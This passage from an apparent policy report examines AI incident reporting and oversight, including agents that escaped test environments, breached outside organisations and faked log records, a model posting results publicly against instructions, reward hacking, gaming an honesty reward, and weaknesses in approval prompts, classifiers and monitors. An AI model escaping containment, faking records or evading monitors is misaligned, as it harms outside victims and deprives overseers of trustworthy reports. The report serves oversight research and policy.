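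These details matter to other developers. A company that read only that a model "escaped" might improve the barrier between its test environment and the internet. After reading the investigation, it would also know to look for agents that pass messages to one another. It would have reason to distrust its logs, because about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successfully faked records of what an agent had done, though METR described the faking as small in scale. This weakens the comparison with a refinery's level gauge, because liquid in a tower can't fake its own level. The federal practices published in October include advice to keep logs where agents can't tamper with them.

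The disclosures also helped settle what kind of failure this was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to some newspapers' descriptions of models "going rogue", saying they confused autonomy with faulty reward functions. The models had been told to do as well as they could on a hacking test. A developer who accepts her explanation would change the scoring as well as the barriers. Anthropic's October report similarly described most of its new cases as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company changed its training and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

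One disclosure can also prompt other developers to check their own systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. This is perhaps the best argument for telling other companies promptly, because they can look for the same problem before they understand its cause.

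But METR could report only on what OpenAI let it examine. The investigators looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. They did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing.

### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

That gap became the focus of a Senate investigation. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI. He used METR's findings to argue that the agents' conduct was alarming, and claimed that OpenAI had known about it and let the tests continue. He also complained that the investigators could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions,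 with answers due by 1 October, and objected to redactions in what OpenAI had released.

OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

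The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) noted the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and a source told Axios that it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

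Developers could reasonably conclude that publishing more gives investigators more evidence to use against them. In the Netherlands, air traffic controllers' reports reportedly halved after a trial that ended without punishment. But OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face breach may not have prompted the FTC's investigation. CBS News reported only that the investigation began in the summer, which could have been before the disclosure.

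Developers kept disclosing incidents after the inquiries began. Later in September OpenAI revealed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, and Anthropic published its October report nine days after the FTC confirmed its investigation. This is only weak evidence that developers remained as candid as before. The companies may have expected the agencies involved to find out anyway, and outsiders cannot count the incidents that developers don't disclose.

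The inquiries are more likely to make reports less detailed than to stop them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The federal practices of October do not mention legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court, so *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A company that follows this advice can still announce an incident but withhold its analysis of the cause, which is what other developers most need.

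The FTC also plans to request information from METR, according to CBS reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation, and the next company may hesitate to let outside researchers in if a regulator can ask for what the researchers learned.

An investigation with legal powers can obtain information that a company would not volunteer. METR's review did not cover whether OpenAI watched its agents misbehave and let the tests continue, which, if true, would be one of the most important facts about the incident. Congress or the FTC could find this out without discouraging other reports if they punished concealment or recklessness but not honestly reported mistakes. Neither has promised to limit punishment in this way.

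The federal government has also put reporting and enforcement unusually close together. The task force designing the new reporting process includes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which is investigating the companies that would report. In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' reports to keep reporting separate from enforcement.

### Proposals for protected reporting

Kara's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, including near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure and share the lessons. He also wants governments to test a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

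Earlier proposals had similar aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported a federal database of voluntary reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and counted near misses as incidents. It also considered how thresholds for mandatory reporting could work alongside voluntary reporting, and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system.

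*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that each developer pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages for participating in good faith. The deposit would give a company a reason to report an incident even if it did not expect the incident to become public. Somebody would still have to judge whether a company with few reports was safe or was failing to report incidents.

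A safe harbour can protect a company in several ways, and they differ greatly in what they cost everyone else:

| What the law could promise | What the developer gains | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use the report itself as evidence | It can write frankly about causes | Little, if investigators can still gather the same facts elsewhere |
| A lower fine for prompt reporting | It has a reason to report early | Some deterrence |
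| No liability for the incident | It has almost nothing to fear from reporting | Victims' compensation, and most of the deterrence |

The first of these would address most of Hoefer's worry about candid reports, and a victim could still sue using server logs or witnesses. Immunity for the whole incident would be much harder to defend, especially since the developer decides how carefully to set up its tests.

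Mandatory reporting of near misses could also produce far too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries to get around a restriction. That company would have 5,200 near misses a year to report. A heavy fine for each omission would encourage it to report everything, as Takáts argued happens with banks. A regulator could ask for full accounts of new or serious near misses and only totals for familiar kinds. It would also need to check the totals, since a developer that monitored more closely would count more near misses.

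Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should not depend only on the largest developers. Anyone can download and run some AI models without the developer seeing what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. A reporting system open to users, victims and independent researchers could record incidents that never appear in a developer's logs.

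### Few companies, strong motives and outside victims

The protections that work for pilots may not suit AI companies. Once NASA removes a pilot's name, a report could have come from any of thousands of crews. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a description of the model and the test would often identify the company. Any protection would therefore have to come mainly from legal limits on how people use a report.

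Developers also have much stronger commercial motives than most individual reporters. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the police tip and the visa applications. A company about to sell shares may want to appear open, but it also has a reason to present each incident as minor. Anthropic described the effects of its October cases as minimal. That seems fair for a tip that went straight to spam, but a regulator should not have to rely on a company's own assessment.

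The most serious objection is that people outside the company need to hear about incidents quickly. When a pilot reports a near miss, usually nobody has been hurt and nobody else needs to check for damage. But Hugging Face had to contain an attack on its own systems, and organisations that had never agreed to be part of a test had to find out whether an agent had taken data or left something behind. According to the TechRadar article, organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days. Philadelphia's police heard after 81 days and the Australian government after 84, so on that schedule both had about a week left to check their logs. Anyone who first heard about Gemini's breaches when Google confirmed them, after about four months, could already have lost the evidence.

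Victims also deserve to know who is responsible. In Clayton's view, "If your product does that, you are responsible." David Krueger, who founded a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, saw no reason to praise OpenAI for its disclosure and said he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk.

These objections count strongly against immunity for harm to outsiders, but much less against protecting reports of near misses. NASA's system and the Danish law both exclude accidents from protection, and a similar division could work for AI. A developer whose agent broke into another organisation would have to tell that organisation promptly and would remain liable for the damage. A developer whose agent tried and failed to leave its test environment could report the attempt without giving regulators or plaintiffs new evidence to use against it. Failed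 attempts and actual breaches may have the same cause, so the protected reports could help prevent breaches.

The division would not always be clear. The visa applications, for example, did no damage, so they look like a near miss, but they reached a live government system whose owner needed to know. A law could require notice to the State Department in such a case and still protect the Anthropic engineers' account of how it happened.

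## Overseeing AI models: approvals, honest self-reports and learning from use

AI developers also try to catch a model's mistakes before they become incidents. They ask people to approve what a model does, train models to report their own faults, and give a new model to a few users first to see what goes wrong. These checks produce useful information only if the people involved are attentive and the model has no reason to hide anything.

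### Approving every command

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 97 in 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but someone may reject a sensible plan just because they wanted something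 else.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. It then compared the testers' decisions with those of a classifier, a program that blocks commands it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

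| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

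Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, a fresh reviewer who saw only 30% of the dangerous commands would block about as many as a tired reviewer who saw them all. Asking for more approvals can therefore fail to stop any more dangerous commands.

Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. It may not explain the whole decline either. Careless testers may be over-represented late in the sessions, because they click through requests quickly and reach their fiftieth sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may check more carefully. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product, which now lets the classifier decide by default. The company still advises users to review risky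 changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the same conclusion, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already turned the approvals off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and almost half of active users had written rules that allowed nearly any command. For these users the requests were barely a precaution, however strong they may have seemed to their designers.

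Staff at AI companies may have similar trouble. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to AI developers. Reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its code. Managers may keep the same review rules while the amount of code grows, or drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision looks reasonable, much as in Dekker's account of drift. But the researchers relied on companies' public descriptions of their practices, so the analysis shows how oversight could weaken but not how often it does.

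Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports one actual case. The company's software flags faulty training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that people would remove the human from the loop once the human stopped contributing. Anthropic's figures are a good argument for doing that with routine commands. But someone still has to look for what the classifier misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this by designing scenarios to defeat it. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

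### Training a model to confess

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. If a model cuts a corner and the grader doesn't notice, admitting it could only lower the score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that removed this penalty.

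Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything uncertain. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the main answer's score.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word sentence, which could have fooled a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

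Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for misbehaving. NASA's system gives pilots less protection, because it excludes deliberate violations. Letting a reckless pilot off completely would be hard to defend, but an answer written in training usually harms nobody. The drawback is that training still rewards the model for cutting corners, so confessing does not discourage it from doing so.

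On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that is a percentage of all cases, not just violations, the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 91% if the model broke them half the time and about 56% if it broke them 10% of the time.

The researchers also tried training the model with a weak grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit it, and its main answers got worse. But its confessions became more accurate even though an equally weak grader scored them, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. That might change as models get better at inventing evidence.

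Almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. American hospitals had the same problem when staff did not recognise harm, and promising not to punish anyone doesn't help in either case. OpenAI also calls the experiment a small proof of concept. Researchers could judge for themselves whether the model had followed its instructions in these tests, but a developer who receives no confession in ordinary use can't tell whether the model behaved well or made a mistake it didn't detect.

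Models can also exploit a reward for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic undid three days of training, partly for this reason. The model was acting like a bank that reports every customer as a precaution. OpenAI's method offers some protection against this, because its grader checks whether a confession is accurate as well as complete.

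A model that is trying to deceive people is a harder case. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested ways of getting the truth from models that state things they believe to be false. The most effective were further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. The researchers chose the settings for these tests, so the techniques may work less well on a model that has learned to deceive in another way.

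### What the grader should not see

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Penalising a model for those signs can remove them from its reasoning without stopping the misconduct. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, therefore advises against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

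OpenAI still wants graders to penalise a model for exploiting flaws in its training tasks, but not for the reasoning that led it to do so. This trades some enforcement for information, as the FAA does when it waives a pilot's fine. A grader that can't see the reasoning will sometimes reward a good-looking answer that the model reached by cheating, but the developer is more likely to find out about the cheating later.

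Companies have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that graders could see the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. Anthropic traced its lapses to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. After investigating, OpenAI became less worried about its particular cases. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

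Even perfect compliance may not preserve this source of information. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI argues in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. In its example, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved during limited, monitored internal use in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added software that monitors a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

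OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. This is close to what Wildavsky meant by trial and error, since small failures revealed a danger nobody had thought to test for. But OpenAI was assessing its own work and replayed only a small set of cases.

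One of the failures also shows why some people object to learning this way. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model also published them on GitHub, a public site for software. Although OpenAI soon withdrew them, other people had already seen the results and used them in their own entries to an AI training contest. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI could not have undone the damage if the model had published private medical records.

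OpenAI partly accepts the objection. It does not propose to discover the danger through use when a model could cause the most severe harm, which it calls the Critical level. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires such models to have adequate safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release them.

A limited release can also miss failures that are serious but rare. If 10,000 monitored sessions pass without a serious failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. After a full release with a million sessions a week, that would mean up to 300 serious failures weekly. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team can draw out everything that the internet will once a model is public, so developers should stop well short of the level they consider dangerous. If he is right, public use reveals more than testing does, but it is also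 more dangerous.

Gradual release is therefore most useful when early failures are milder versions of later ones, or at least share their causes. It would do much less to prevent a disaster that comes without smaller warnings.

### When Anthropic stopped its hacking tests

Anthropic regularly tests whether its unreleased models can break into computer systems, and asks outside companies to run some of the tests. It needs the results to design safeguards. The models take these tests without their usual safeguards, because those safeguards would hide what the models can do.

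On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts. It quickly found signs that models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, six had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In the worst case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

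The precaution brought a real danger under control, but it also cut off a source of information about what unreleased models could do. Tests inside Anthropic resumed fairly soon, while external tests stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. The external tests had resumed by 31 August, so that pause lasted at most 39 days.

How much Anthropic lost depends on whether it kept training its models in the meantime. If a company stops testing but keeps training, a model's abilities may grow while nobody is measuring them. Anthropic reduced this risk by also pausing its higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some of its own work over safety concerns.

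The pause also gave Anthropic time to use information it already had. Evidence of the earliest break-ins had been in the transcripts since April, but the company generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 141,006 would have had a 64% chance of missing all six break-ins.

Before external testing resumed, Anthropic asked its partners to seal test environments off from the internet by default and check the seal before each evaluation. They must also tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor each run so they can stop it. If these rules had been in place earlier, Anthropic might not have needed to stop testing.

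A longer pause earlier in the year had a similar benefit. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. During that month it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and it put those back into use only after fixing them.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and stopped some tests until it could move them to more secure systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work. Without that priority, the pause could have delayed the experiments that might show whether it was safe to continue.

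### Learning with less at risk

Developers have three main ways to keep learning while limiting the damage a model can do:

| Method | What limits the harm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Few users at first, and a review before each expansion | Rare failures |
| Contained tests | No connection to real systems | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Embedded evaluators | People outside the company check its safeguards | Anything the company doesn't let them see or publish |

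OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes its version of staged release. A model starts in sealed research systems, then goes to employees, then to outside users, with a safety review before each move. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Restricting access can also stop people from finding other dangers. In June, during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, dozens of security leaders warned that the government could discourage companies from building tools that find and fix software flaws (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). This was a prediction, not a measured loss. A developer can reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders access before the general public gets it.

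Contained tests let researchers cause a serious failure on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in scenarios where a second model simulated every computer system it touched. The model attacked the simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same scenarios. The simulation let Anthropic study, without putting anyone at risk, how bad training might lead to a dangerous model, but it can't establish how often a model would do this in real use.

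Containment can also make a test less realistic, and a model that detects the test may behave better than usual. In its guidelines, OpenAI advises developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested. By contrast, Anthropic's models broke into real systems partly because they believed they were still in a simulation.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can check both its tests and its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher working at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several flaws in its monitoring system, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could have missed any misbehaviour in those actions and gone on believing that its agents were behaving well.

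OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. The pilot therefore improved feedback to OpenAI much more than feedback to the public.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it had argued that evaluators need deep and lasting access to check four claims about a model:

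- Its training did not reward working against its developer.
- Demanding tests find no tendency to do so.
- It has never tried to do so during internal use.
- Its reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

An outside tester can examine the finished model, but only someone with access to the company's internal records can check the third claim, which is about what the model has already done inside the company.

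In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and OpenAI's choice of evaluators. But he argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

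Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about a problem that left no trace in the records, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had refused and how this limited its conclusions.
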